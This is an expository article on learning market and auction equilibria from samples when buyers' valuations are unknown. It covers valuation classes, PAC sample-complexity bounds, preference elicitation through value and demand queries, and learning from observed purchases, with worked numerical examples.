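# Learning market and auction equilibria from samples when buyers' valuations are unknown

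## Markets, valuations, equilibrium and learning from examples

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an assignment of goods to buyers such that, at those prices, no buyer would rather have a different bundle of goods. It is a basic concept in microeconomics and describes a market in which what buyers want matches what is for sale. Computing an equilibrium usually starts from the buyers' valuations, which specify how much each buyer would pay for every possible combination of goods. Learning an equilibrium from samples means finding an exact or approximate equilibrium without full valuations, using only a limited number of observations, such as the values that buyers put on a few bundles or the purchases they made at a few prices. The subject belongs partly to economics and partly to learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a program needs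 before its predictions about new cases become reliable.

### Why valuations are unknown

A bundle is any set of a seller's k different goods, including the empty set. Each good is either in the bundle or out of it, so there are 2^k bundles, which is 1,024 for ten goods, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. A valuation is a function v that gives a buyer's value v(S) for every bundle S. Most authors add two mild conditions, that the empty bundle is worth nothing and that an extra good never lowers a bundle's value. Without some further pattern, writing down a valuation takes a table with 2^k entries.

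The size of this table is a constant problem in auction design. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026), on auctions run by neural networks, describes the growth in the number of bundles as the dominant bottleneck for every method that lists them all. Reporting full preferences over packages also burdens both bidders and auctioneer, as *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) notes, so practical auctions restrict the form of reports.

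Bidders ignore most bundles. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a simulation of Canada's auction of 3800 MHz radio spectrum, limits each simulated bidder to the bundles the real bidder bid on, partly because earlier work found that spectrum bidders often settle on a small set of bundles before the auction opens. Even a complete record of the bids is therefore only a sample of each bidder's valuation. Shops know even less about their customers' valuations. *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a retailer that has records of past purchases and wants to estimate what a customer would pay for a bundle it has never offered. Some companies ask customers directly, as one airline did when it surveyed them about a "reasonable" price for in-flight internet.

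### The budget market and the quasi-linear market

A market outcome assigns a bundle of goods to each buyer, with no good going to two buyers, and sets a price for each good. The price p(S) of a bundle S is the sum of the prices of the goods in it. A competitive equilibrium is a market outcome in which no buyer prefers another bundle at the given prices. Which bundle a buyer prefers depends on what money is worth to the buyer outside the market, and two models differ on this point.

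In a budget market, or Fisher market, each buyer has a fixed budget b and places no value on leftover money. The buyer takes the bundle with the highest v(S) among those with p(S) ≤ b. This fits cases where the money is artificial. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2017) gives the examples of allocating courses to students and donated food to food banks. In a quasi-linear market, the money is real and buyers value what they keep. Values are amounts of money, and the buyer takes the bundle with the largest surplus, v(S) − p(S).

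A small example shows how much the two can differ. Two rooms are available, one large and one small, and Ann and Ben each want at most one room. Ann values the large room at 6 and the small one at 4, while Ben values them at 5 and 1.

Suppose first that this is a budget market in which Ann has a budget of 3 and Ben has a budget of 2. Price the large room at 3 and the small room at 2. Ann can afford either room but not both, and takes the large one. Ben can afford only the small one, and takes it. Neither can afford anything they would like better, so this is an equilibrium. Ann gets the large room in every equilibrium that leaves no room empty, because she can pay any price for it that Ben can.

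Now suppose the market is quasi-linear, and the large room is priced at 4 and the small one at 1. Ann's surplus is 6 − 4 = 2 from the large room and 4 − 1 = 3 from the small one, so she takes the small one. Ben's surplus is 5 − 4 = 1 from the large room and 1 − 1 = 0 from the small one, so he takes the large one. This reverses the earlier assignment. No prices can restore it, because the large room would have to cost both at most 2 more than the small one for Ann to choose it and at least 4 more for Ben to choose the small one.

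The total value to the buyers is 6 + 1 = 7 in the budget market and 4 + 5 = 9 in the quasi-linear one, and the difference reflects what an equilibrium guarantees in each. Every equilibrium in a quasi-linear market maximises total value. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) call this the first welfare theorem for the setting. An equilibrium in a budget market guarantees only that no reassignment helps one buyer without hurting another. Babaioff and colleagues argue that adding up values across buyers is inappropriate in a budget market, since there is no common currency in which to compare them. Later work on learning equilibria still adds them up, sometimes after rescaling each buyer's values to match their budget, in which case the results depend partly on the rescaling.

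An equilibrium need not exist in either market. In the budget market, the simplest failure has one good and two buyers with budgets of exactly 1. At any price up to 1 both want the good, and above 1 neither can afford it. If the budgets are instead 1 + ε and 1, a price between them gives an equilibrium, so papers on budget markets commonly assume that no two budgets are equal. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) shows that tiny random changes to the budgets guarantee an equilibrium for any number of buyers with up to three goods, and for two buyers with four goods. With five goods, some two-buyer market has no equilibrium over a whole interval of budgets.

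A quasi-linear market with two goods and two buyers can have no equilibrium. Suppose the goods are two adjoining plots of land. Ann wants to build on both and values the pair at 3, but a single plot is useless to her. Ben wants a vegetable garden and values one plot, or both, at 2. If Ann gets both plots, she pays at most 3, so one of them costs at most 1.5 and Ben wants it. If Ben gets a plot, he pays at most 2 for it, and the other plot must be free because it adds nothing for whoever holds it. The pair then costs at most 2, so Ann wants both. The same two people do have an equilibrium in a budget market. Give Ann a budget of 3 and Ben a budget of 2, and price each plot at 2. Ben buys one plot. Ann cannot afford the pair, and she is willing to buy the other plot because leftover money is worth nothing to her.

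Both examples assume that every good goes to a buyer. Without this requirement, prices so high that no buyer could afford any good would count as an equilibrium of a budget market, because buyers left with nothing could not afford anything better.

"Walrasian equilibrium" refers to different markets in different papers. Lehmann and colleagues use the term for the quasi-linear market, while *The Price is (Probably) Right* (Viswanathan, Lev and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the budget market. A theorem about Walrasian equilibria therefore carries over from one paper to another only if both concern the same market. The quickest way to tell is to check whether the buyers have budgets or subtract prices from values. In both models, buyers react to prices and do not try to influence them. For bidders who do try to influence prices, auction theory uses Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's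 strategy is a best reply given beliefs about the others' values.

### Classes of valuations

Economists and computer scientists sort valuations into classes by how a good's value to the buyer depends on which other goods the buyer has. This dependence mostly determines whether an equilibrium exists and whether anyone can learn a valuation from a reasonable number of examples.

| Class | Rule | Example |
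|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its goods | A book worth 12 and a pen worth 3 are worth 15 together |
| Unit-demand | A bundle is worth as much as its best single good | A tenant who can live in only one of several flats |
| Single-minded | A bundle is worth 1 if it contains everything in one wanted set, and 0 otherwise | A traveller who needs both a flight and a hotel room |
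| Gross substitutes | When some goods become dearer, the buyer still wants the goods whose prices have not changed | A holidaymaker who wants a snowboard no less when skis become dearer |
| Submodular | An extra good adds less, or at any rate no more, when the buyer already has more | A phone company that values radio licences by the people they cover, where the regions overlap |
| XOS | The value is the highest of several additive valuations | A traveller who will visit one city and adds up the attractions there |
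| Subadditive | Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | Three identical tools, worth 2 for one, 3 for two and 5 for all three |

In symbols, v is submodular if v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all bundles S and T, and subadditive if v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T). Five of the classes form a chain with additive valuations at one end, and unit-demand valuations can take the place of the additive ones:

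additive ⊂ gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive

Additive and unit-demand valuations overlap only in trivial cases, so neither class contains the other. Lehmann and colleagues proved, with an example at every step, that from gross substitutes upwards each class strictly contains the one before it.

A valuation can be submodular without having the gross substitutes property. In one example, three goods are worth 2, 2 and 4, and a buyer values a bundle at the sum of its goods' values, capped at 4. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the buyer's best choice is the first two goods, with a surplus of 3. If the price of the first good rises to 2, the best choice becomes the third good alone, with a surplus of 2. The buyer no longer wants the second good even though its price hasn't changed, which violates gross substitutes.

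An XOS valuation need not be submodular. Suppose any one or two of three identical goods are worth 2 and all three are worth 3. The second good adds nothing and the third adds 1, but under submodularity the added value could not increase. The valuation of the three tools in the table is subadditive but not XOS. If it were XOS, some additive valuation would give the full set 5 without giving any subset more than its actual value. That additive valuation would give its two best goods at least two thirds of 5, or 10/3, but a pair is worth only 3.

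Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that a quasi-linear market has an equilibrium whenever every buyer's valuation is in the gross substitutes class. Gul and Stacchetti proved a near-converse in 1999, showing that for any buyer outside the class, there are unit-demand buyers whose addition gives a market with no equilibrium. Ann and Ben with their two plots are an example, since Ben is unit-demand and Ann is outside the class. A valuation over k goods is a list of 2^k − 1 numbers, and Lehmann and colleagues showed that with three or more goods the gross substitutes valuations have zero volume in the space of all such lists, whereas the submodular ones have positive volume. A small random error in each number almost surely moves a valuation out of the gross substitutes class. A valuation estimated from imperfect data is therefore likely to fall outside the class even if the buyer's true valuation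 is in it.

In budget markets the hierarchy of valuation classes matters less for existence, because a buyer's choices depend only on how they rank bundles. Suppose a buyer values two goods at 1 and 2 separately and at 10 together. The goods are strong complements, but replacing 10 with 2.5 makes the valuation submodular without changing the ranking. Babaioff and colleagues showed that a submodular valuation can represent any ranking that has no ties and in which adding goods to a bundle always moves it up.

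Single-minded buyers fall outside the chain unless they want only one good. A traveller who needs both a flight and a hotel room gets 0 from each alone and 1 from the pair. Since 1 is more than 0 + 0, the valuation is not even subadditive, and the goods are complements for this buyer. Relabelling the values does not help here either, because the traveller ranks the flight alone, the room alone and nothing at all equally, and ranks the pair above all three.

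### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard account of learning from examples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

The learner sees m bundles drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, along with the buyer's value for each. The distribution might reflect which packages a shop puts together. The learner also knows that the buyer's valuation belongs to a class H, such as the class of single-minded valuations. From the samples, the learner must choose a hypothesis h, which is a guess at the whole valuation. The error of h is the probability that it gives the wrong value for a new bundle from the same distribution.

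The standard uses two numbers, ε and δ. The first is the error that the learner is willing to tolerate, and the second is the tolerated chance that an unlucky draw of samples leads to a larger error. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. A learning rule succeeds if it meets the standard for every distribution and whichever valuation in H is the true one. The sample complexity of H is the number of samples needed for this. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that this strong requirement is reasonable because the learner is tested on the same distribution that supplied the samples, so a kind of bundle that almost never appears in the samples will almost never appear in the test.

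A hypothesis is consistent if none of the samples contradicts it. If H is finite, any rule that returns a consistent hypothesis is good enough, and the argument takes only a few lines. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. The chance that one random bundle fails to expose a particular bad hypothesis is less than 1 − ε. The chance that m independent bundles all fail to is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are |H| hypotheses, so the chance that at least one bad hypothesis survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

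m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Harvey Mudd College's *Learning Theory* slides credit this theorem to Haussler in 1988. Its bound on the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so a very large class can still need few samples.

Single-minded buyers illustrate the bound. Such a buyer wants a set of goods D, and D determines the valuation. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate D as the intersection of all the sampled bundles that had value to the buyer, or as the set of all k goods if no sampled bundle had value. Every bundle with value contains D, so the estimate does too, though it may also contain goods the buyer does not want.

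Suppose the traveller wants a flight and a hotel room, and two sampled bundles were worth 1: flight, hotel, car and tour; and flight, hotel, car and insurance. Their intersection is flight, hotel and car. Wrongly including the car causes errors only on bundles that have the flight and the hotel but no car, which are estimated to be worth 0 when they are worth 1. The first such bundle in the samples removes the car from the estimate. The estimate never puts a bundle above its true value, which makes the rule useful for computing equilibria as well as for prediction.

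The estimate is consistent with the samples. Every sample that had value contains the intersection by construction, and every sample that had none lacks some good in D and therefore in the intersection. The finite-class bound therefore applies, with 2^k possible wanted sets. For k = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| = 20 × 0.693 = 13.86 and ln(1/δ) = 3.00, so the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.1 = 168.6. Thus 169 samples suffice, although there are more than a million bundles. For the thirty goods, 238 samples suffice.

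The sample bound grows in proportion to the number of buyers as well as the number of goods. If ten buyers each value the same sampled bundles, we can treat their ten wanted sets as a single hypothesis from a class of size 2^200, and count an error whenever the estimate is wrong for at least one buyer. With the same k, ε and δ, the bound rises to 1,417 samples.

Assuming a single-minded buyer keeps these numbers small. If the buyer could instead like or dislike each of the million bundles in any pattern, the class would have 2^(2^20) members, and the bound would give more than seven million samples, several times the number of bundles.

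An upper bound on the number of examples needed does not rule out a learning rule that needs far fewer. Ruling that out requires a different measure of a class's size, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is defined for yes-or-no hypotheses. The same measure is needed for infinite classes, where ln|H| is infinite and gives no useful bound. A class shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling those examples yes or no, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

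The simplest case is a single good offered at different prices. A buyer with value v accepts every price up to v and refuses any higher price. There are infinitely many possible values v, yet the VC dimension is 1, because a single price can be accepted or refused, but no such buyer accepts the higher of two prices and refuses the lower.

For single-minded buyers and k goods, the VC dimension is exactly k. The k bundles that each lack exactly one good can be shattered. For any labelling of these bundles, let the wanted set be the goods missing from the bundles labelled no. A bundle then lacks a wanted good exactly when its label is no. No set of k + 1 bundles can be shattered, because that would take 2^(k+1) different hypotheses and there are only 2^k.

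Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, state a theorem relating this dimension, d, to sample complexity. For some constants α₁ and α₂, every PAC learning rule needs at least (α₁/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) samples, and a rule that returns consistent hypotheses needs at most (α₂/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)). For a single-minded buyer, the number of samples any rule needs therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of goods. For a buyer with arbitrary likes and dislikes, d is 2^k, so every rule needs a number of samples exponential in k.

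A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite (Shafer, 2021, *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning*). This condition always holds for bundles of finitely many goods, so it does not distinguish one class of valuations from another. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also require the number of samples to grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of goods, the number of buyers, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). For valuations with more than two possible values, related measures such as the graph dimension replace the VC dimension.

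A competitive equilibrium must account for every bundle a buyer could choose, including bundles that the distribution never produces. This makes it hard to find one with PAC learning, because a learned valuation is reliable on bundles like those in the sample but may be badly wrong on the rest. One option is to require estimates that are accurate on all bundles, which takes more than random samples of bundles. Another is to relax the equilibrium to a PAC equilibrium, a market outcome whose conditions a newly sampled bundle is unlikely to violate.

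## Learning what buyers want from questions and purchases, 2001 to 2014

Researchers first approached unknown valuations by working out which questions to ask buyers. They studied combinatorial auctions, in which buyers can bid on bundles as well as single goods and the auctioneer wants the assignment with the highest total value. Buyers cannot bid on every bundle when there are a billion of them. Blum, Jackson and colleagues point out in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (2004) that buyers therefore waste effort on bundles they will not win and fail to bid on others they would have won. In 2001 Conen and Sandholm proposed software that would question buyers, choosing each question based on the answers so far, an approach called preference elicitation.

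### Value queries and demand queries

In a value query, the auctioneer names a bundle and the buyer replies with their value for it. In a demand query, the auctioneer quotes prices and the buyer replies with the bundle they would buy. Because the market is quasi-linear, this bundle maximizes the buyer's surplus, v(S) − p(S).

A single demand query can be very informative. Suppose one of two buyers has an additive valuation and the other's valuation could be anything. The auctioneer asks the additive buyer for the value of each good, then asks the other buyer which bundle they would choose if those values were the prices. That bundle maximises the second buyer's value minus the additive buyer's value for the same goods, so total value is highest when the second buyer gets it and the additive buyer gets the rest. With k goods, this takes k + 1 queries. Blum and colleagues credit the observation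 to Nisan.

Buyers may lie if they expect to gain from it. Blum and colleagues address this with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, under which each buyer pays the value the others lose because of that buyer's presence. If the questioning finds the exact best assignment, answering honestly is then a buyer's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. Most of this work therefore assumes honest answers.

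Nisan and Segal proved that if buyers can have any valuation in which extra goods never lower the value, finding even an approximately best assignment can take exponentially many messages, whatever type of question is asked. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that as the number of goods grew, their methods collected a vanishing fraction of the information that full bidding would collect. The two results are compatible because k goods form 2^k bundles, and a small fraction of 2^k can still be very large.

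For restricted classes of valuations, existing methods from learning theory could be used. In Angluin's exact learning model, a learner must identify an unknown function completely and can ask for its output on any input. When the function is a buyer's valuation, such a request is a value query. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm (2003) used this connection in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* to find classes of valuations that an auctioneer can learn with few questions.

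One of their classes consists of valuations that form a tree with each good at the end of one branch. Where branches meet, the buyer adds up the values below, takes the highest, or adds them up only if none is zero. A traveller who needs both a flight to a city and a room there, and will visit only one city, has such a valuation. If the tree contains only sums and maxima, the auctioneer can determine it by asking about every good and every pair. Two goods' branches meet at a sum if the pair is worth the total of their separate values, and at a maximum if it is worth only as much as the more valuable good. Twenty goods require 20 + 190 = 210 questions, whereas asking about every bundle would take about a million. Trees with all three operations need more questions, but the number still grows only with the square of k.

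Zinkevich and colleagues also considered a buyer with t jobs to do, each of which needs its own set of tools. A bundle is worth the total value of the jobs it makes possible. The auctioneer starts with all the goods and removes them one at a time, putting a good back whenever its removal leaves a bundle with no value. The remaining goods are the tools for one job. The auctioneer then subtracts that job's value from the value of every bundle that contains those tools and searches for the next job, until the full set of goods has no value. The number of questions grows in proportion to t·k. Santi and colleagues (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that the union of two classes of valuations that are easy to elicit is also easy to elicit, so the auctioneer need not know which class a buyer's valuation belongs to.

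### When the best assignment is easier or harder to find than the valuations

An auctioneer can often decide who should get which items with much less information than the buyers' full valuations. Blum and colleagues give the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set and at most $50 for anything less. If the only other buyer would pay at most $50 for the complete set, the collector should get everything, whatever the buyers' other values are.

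They also constructed a class of valuations for which learning takes far more queries than finding the best assignment. A buyer in this class values every bundle of at least a certain size at 1, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size, which is worth 0. Finding that exception among thirty goods can take more than 145 million value queries, while finding the best assignment between two such buyers takes about nine. The auctioneer finds the size for the first buyer by repeated halving, then finds two bundles of that size that the buyer values at 1. The first buyer gets one of these bundles and the second buyer gets the remaining goods. If the remaining goods are worth nothing to the second buyer, the auctioneer gives the first buyer the other bundle instead.

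The reverse can also happen. Suppose k goods are arranged in a square grid, and one buyer is satisfied with any complete row and another with any complete column. No assignment satisfies both, because every row shares a good with every column. Now suppose a coin is flipped for each good, and the row buyer is also satisfied with the set of all goods that land heads, and the column buyer with the set of all goods that land tails. Giving each buyer that set satisfies both.

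To find this assignment, the auctioneer must ask the row buyer about bundles that contain no complete row. Such a bundle lacks at least one good from each row, and it satisfies the buyer only if every missing good came up tails. The chance of this is at most 2^(−√k), and the same bound holds for the column buyer. Blum and colleagues conclude that the auctioneer needs at least ½ · 2^√k − 2 value queries on average, which is 510 for 100 goods and more than 500 million for 900. The number still grows exponentially in √k even if the auctioneer can also use demand queries with a price for each good.

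These valuations are easy to learn approximately. Each is defined by a list of at most √k + 1 satisfying bundles, so the sample bound for finite classes applies. For 900 goods, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 193,000 random samples are enough. The learned valuation may still be wrong on rare bundles, and the best assignment here consists of two such bundles.

### An auction that stops before it knows the valuations

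Exact learning also uses equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a complete guess at the function and receives either a confirmation or an input where the guess is wrong. A buyer can hardly check a guess about a billion bundles, so Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, replaced these queries with demand queries. The auctioneer proposes a bundle and prices, and the buyer either accepts the bundle or names one they would rather have at those prices.

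Their prices are more flexible than those of a competitive equilibrium, because a bundle's price need not be the sum of the prices of its goods, and two buyers can face different prices for the same bundle. In an equilibrium with such prices, known as Lindahl prices, every buyer gets a bundle they like best at those prices, and the seller could not earn more from any other assignment. Bikhchandani and Ostroy showed that these prices always exist. In the earlier example of the two adjoining plots, no prices for single plots gave an equilibrium, but the seller can reach one by charging Ann 2.5 for the pair and nothing for a single plot, and charging Ben 2 for one plot or both. Ann then buys the pair, and Ben is content to buy nothing.

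The method of Lahaie and Parkes repeats four steps:

1. The auctioneer keeps an estimate of each buyer's valuation, which can start at zero for every bundle.
2. The auctioneer computes the assignment that would be best if the estimates were correct, and Lindahl prices that support it.
3. Each buyer sees their proposed bundle and prices.
4. If everyone accepts, the auction ends. Otherwise the auctioneer corrects the estimate for a buyer who objected and goes back to the second step.

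According to the estimate, the proposed bundle is at least as good for the buyer as any other at the quoted prices. If the buyer objects because they prefer another bundle, the estimate must be wrong about at least one of the two, and value queries on both show which.

The way the auctioneer corrects its estimate depends on how it represents the buyer's valuation. A common choice is the XOR bid, a list of bundles and their values in which any bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. When the estimate is wrong about a bundle, the auctioneer removes goods one at a time, putting a good back if the bundle's true value falls without it. Removing any good from the remaining bundle would lower its value, so that bundle must be on the buyer's list, and the auctioneer adds it to the estimate.

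Suppose the goods are a flight, a hotel room and a tour. Ann values the flight and room together at 9 and the tour at 2. Ben values the room at 6 and the tour at 5. Neither values having both options more than having the better one alone. The auctioneer does not know these preferences.

In the first round both estimates are zero, so the auctioneer proposes nothing to either buyer and quotes a price of zero for everything. Ann names the flight and room, and Ben names the room. Value queries show that the pair is worth 9 to Ann, that neither item is worth anything to her alone, and that the room is worth 6 to Ben.

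In the second round, the best assignment under the estimates gives Ann the pair, since 9 is more than 6. The auctioneer charges Ann 6 for any bundle containing the pair, charges Ben 6 for any bundle containing the room, and leaves everything else free. Ann accepts with a surplus of 3. Ben, who is assigned nothing, asks for the free tour, which a value query shows is worth 5 to him.

In the third round, giving Ann the pair and Ben the tour has the highest estimated total value, 14. Ann's price for the pair is 1. Ben pays nothing for the tour, and any bundle with the room would cost him 1. Ann's surplus is 8, and Ben's is 5 whether he takes the tour or the room, so both accept and the auction ends.

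The assignment maximizes total value under the true valuations, even though the auctioneer never learned that Ann values the tour at 2. At these prices, no other assignment gives the seller more revenue, and none gives either buyer a larger surplus, because both buyers compared bundles using their true values. Total value is the sum of the surpluses and the revenue, so no other assignment has a higher total.

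The choice of prices affects how much buyers reveal. Charging Ann the full 9 for the pair in the third round would also have supported the assignment under the estimates, but Ann would then have preferred the free tour and revealed its value. Lahaie and Parkes conjectured that buyers generally reveal less when supporting prices are lower.

Learning a list of t bundles takes at most t·k value queries and t + 1 equivalence queries, where k is the number of goods. For the grid of 900 goods, each buyer's list has 31 bundles, which gives at most 27,900 value queries and 32 equivalence queries per buyer. These counts are consistent with the lower bounds for the grid, because the bound of more than 500 million applies to value queries alone, and the bound that also covers demand queries allows prices only for single goods. With prices for whole bundles, the auctioneer can convey its entire estimate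 to the buyer in a demand query.

The savings depend on the list of bundles being short. An additive valuation over k goods needs 2^k − 1 listed bundles, one for every nonempty bundle. The same valuation needs only k terms when written as a polynomial with a variable for each good, and Lahaie and Parkes describe a learner for polynomials too. The valuation of a buyer who wants any single good takes k listed bundles but 2^k − 1 polynomial terms. Lahaie and Parkes count only the communication, although computing the best assignment for the estimates can itself be hard. They leave buyers' incentives to lie for later work.

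### Learning from purchases

A shop can rarely question its customers at length, but it can see what they buy. Economists have studied purchase records since Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference, mostly to find out whether some utility function could explain them. Afriat showed in 1967 that if any utility function in which more is better can explain a finite record, so can a concave one, in which extra amounts bring diminishing returns. A function that explains past purchases may not predict future ones well, and in 2006 Beigman and Vohra recast the subject as a problem of prediction from random examples.

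In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) consider a buyer choosing among k divisible goods, where a bundle contains an amount between 0 and 1 of each. Every day, prices and a budget B are drawn from an unknown distribution, and the buyer purchases the best bundle they can afford. Leftover money is worth nothing to them, as in a budget market. The learner sees the prices, the budget and the purchase, but never a value. From m days of this data, the learner must estimate the buyer's utility function. On a new day, the affordable bundle that is best under the estimate should, with probability at least 1 − ε, be worth as much to the buyer as the one they choose. The learner may fail to meet this standard with probability δ.

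Beigman and Vohra proved that no finite number of days is enough if the only assumptions are that more is better and that returns diminish. They used the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension for functions with numerical outputs. It is the largest number of inputs at which the functions in a class can go above or below chosen levels by a fixed margin, in every combination. This dimension is infinite for the class of functions that the two assumptions allow.

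For example, a buyer might have a daily budget that varies between 0.5 and 1 and spend all of it on either tea or coffee, in no apparent pattern. Both goods always cost 1 per unit. Purchases rule out a fixed utility function only if they form a loop, such as buying bundle X when Y was affordable and buying Y when X was cheaper. No loop can arise here because any bundle bought with a larger budget is unaffordable on days with a smaller one. Every pattern of purchases therefore fits some utility function, and by Afriat's theorem a concave one. Even a hundred days of purchases do not restrict what the buyer might choose at a new budget.

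This buyer may switch entirely from tea to coffee when the budget rises by a penny. Beigman and Vohra showed that a condition limiting such jumps makes the dimension finite and prediction possible. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) similarly shows that if budgets are drawn at random and demand is mildly smooth, any model that fits enough purchases must come close to the buyer's true behaviour.

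Zadimoghaddam and Roth restricted the utility function instead. If it is linear, so that each unit of good i adds a fixed value vᵢ, the buyer purchases goods in order of value per unit of money until the budget runs out. If the buyer gets more of good 1 than of good 2 when their prices are 2 and 1, then v₁/v₂ is at least 2. If the buyer gets more of good 2 when the prices are 5 and 1, the ratio is at most 5. The learner keeps such bounds for every pair of goods. At new prices of 6 and 1, it predicts that the buyer will purchase good 2 first. It can predict the order unless the price ratio falls between the bounds. As purchases accumulate, the bounds tighten until new price ratios rarely fall between them. With ε = δ, this takes on the order of k² ln(k²/ε)/ε observations.

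Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the quadratic dependence on k to a linear one. They treat every possible purchase as a label. Given the prices and budget, a linear buyer chooses the label with the highest score, and the score is linear in the k unknown values. A hypothesis of this kind can be reconstructed from about k of the observed purchases, however many labels there are. The resulting bound is on the order of

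(k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The bound is close to the best possible. Balcan and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least on the order of ((k − 1) + ln(1/δ))/ε observations. Their example has k − 1 kinds of day, one for each good j other than the first. On day j, goods 1 and j cost 1, the others cost 10, and the budget is 1. The buyer chooses whichever of goods 1 and j is worth more to them, and their choice on one kind of day gives no information about their choices on the others.

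They also found bounds for three other kinds of utility function, and for a learner who can set the prices and budget and watch the response. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except where it gives an exact number. L is the number of bits needed to write down each parameter.

| Utility function | Purchases needed at random prices | Purchases needed at prices the learner sets |
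|---|---|---|
| Linear: each good has a fixed value per unit | k/ε | Lk |
| Separable piecewise-linear concave: each good's value per unit falls in at most κ steps | κk/ε, if the learner knows the length of each step | Lκk |
| Constant elasticity of substitution: (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ) for amounts xⱼ | k/ε, if the learner knows ρ | 2 |
| Leontief: goods are useful only in fixed proportions, as in a recipe | 1 | 1 |

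A purchase can be more informative than a value when the buyer is Leontief, meaning that they need goods in fixed proportions. Someone who needs flour and eggs for a recipe buys them in the recipe's proportions, so one purchase reveals those proportions. The value of a random bundle depends only on whichever ingredient runs out first, and Balcan and colleagues' bound for learning from such values is on the order of k ln(k/δ)/ε.

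A learner who can choose the prices can use binary search to learn a linear buyer's valuation. The learner makes all but two goods prohibitively expensive, sets the budget so low that the buyer can afford only their favourite of the two, and adjusts one price until the buyer switches to the other good. Zhang and Conitzer later extended this kind of search to a buyer whose valuation is additive up to a fixed number of goods, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*.

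The bounds for random prices in the first three rows also hold for indivisible goods and volume discounts, although the computation may then be slow. If a buyer's purchases don't always fit a linear model, and the best such model mispredicts a share η of them, a learner can still reach an error rate of at most η + ε, but the number of observations it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

A good predictor of purchases is not enough by itself to compute an equilibrium, because its guarantee covers only prices like those in the record, and equilibrium prices may be quite different. Purchases in a budget market also cannot reveal the scale of a buyer's values, since doubling every value does not change what the buyer purchases. Computing an equilibrium requires predictions for every buyer at once. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (2014) gives algorithms for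 a merchant who learns by setting prices, but it leaves the case of several buyers with different utility functions to future work.

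## Which classes of valuations can be learned from sampled bundles, 2011 onwards

If a valuation belongs to one of the simplest classes, a learner who sees the values of randomly drawn bundles, and not only purchases, can predict the values of new bundles from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. For broader classes, including gross substitutes, no polynomial number of samples guarantees even a good approximation.

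### Additive, low-degree and unit-demand valuations

If the valuation is additive, the learner can use linear algebra to find the values of some new bundles. Each bundle is represented by a row of k zeros and ones, with a one for each good it contains. If some linear combination of the sampled rows equals the row of a new bundle, the same combination of the sampled values gives the new bundle's value. For example, if a flight and a room are worth 9 together, the room and a tour 7, and the tour and a car 6, then the flight and the car are worth 9 − 7 + 6 = 8, even though the learner cannot tell what any of the four is worth alone.

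Among m + 1 bundles drawn at random, at most k have rows that are not linear combinations of the other rows, because such rows are linearly independent. The last bundle drawn is as likely to be one of these as any other, so the expected chance that the first m samples do not determine a new bundle's value is at most k/(m + 1). With 30 goods and 599 samples, this bound is 30/600, or 5%.

That figure is an average over all possible samples, and some samples give worse results. Keeping the probability of an error above ε to at most δ takes more samples. Each sampled bundle outside the span of the earlier ones adds one dimension to the span, which can happen at most k times. While such bundles still make up more than a share ε of the distribution, the next ln(k/δ)/ε samples include at least one with probability at least 1 − δ/k. So k ln(k/δ)/ε samples are enough, or about 3,840 for 30 goods with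 ε and δ both at 5%.

The same argument covers low-degree valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values plus a positive or negative adjustment for each small group of goods in it. The adjustments can represent substitutes as well as complements. With 30 goods and adjustments for pairs, there are 30 + 435 = 465 unknown numbers, and 9,299 samples bring the expected chance of an undetermined bundle down to 5%. Adding adjustments for triples raises the unknowns to 4,525 and the samples to 90,499.

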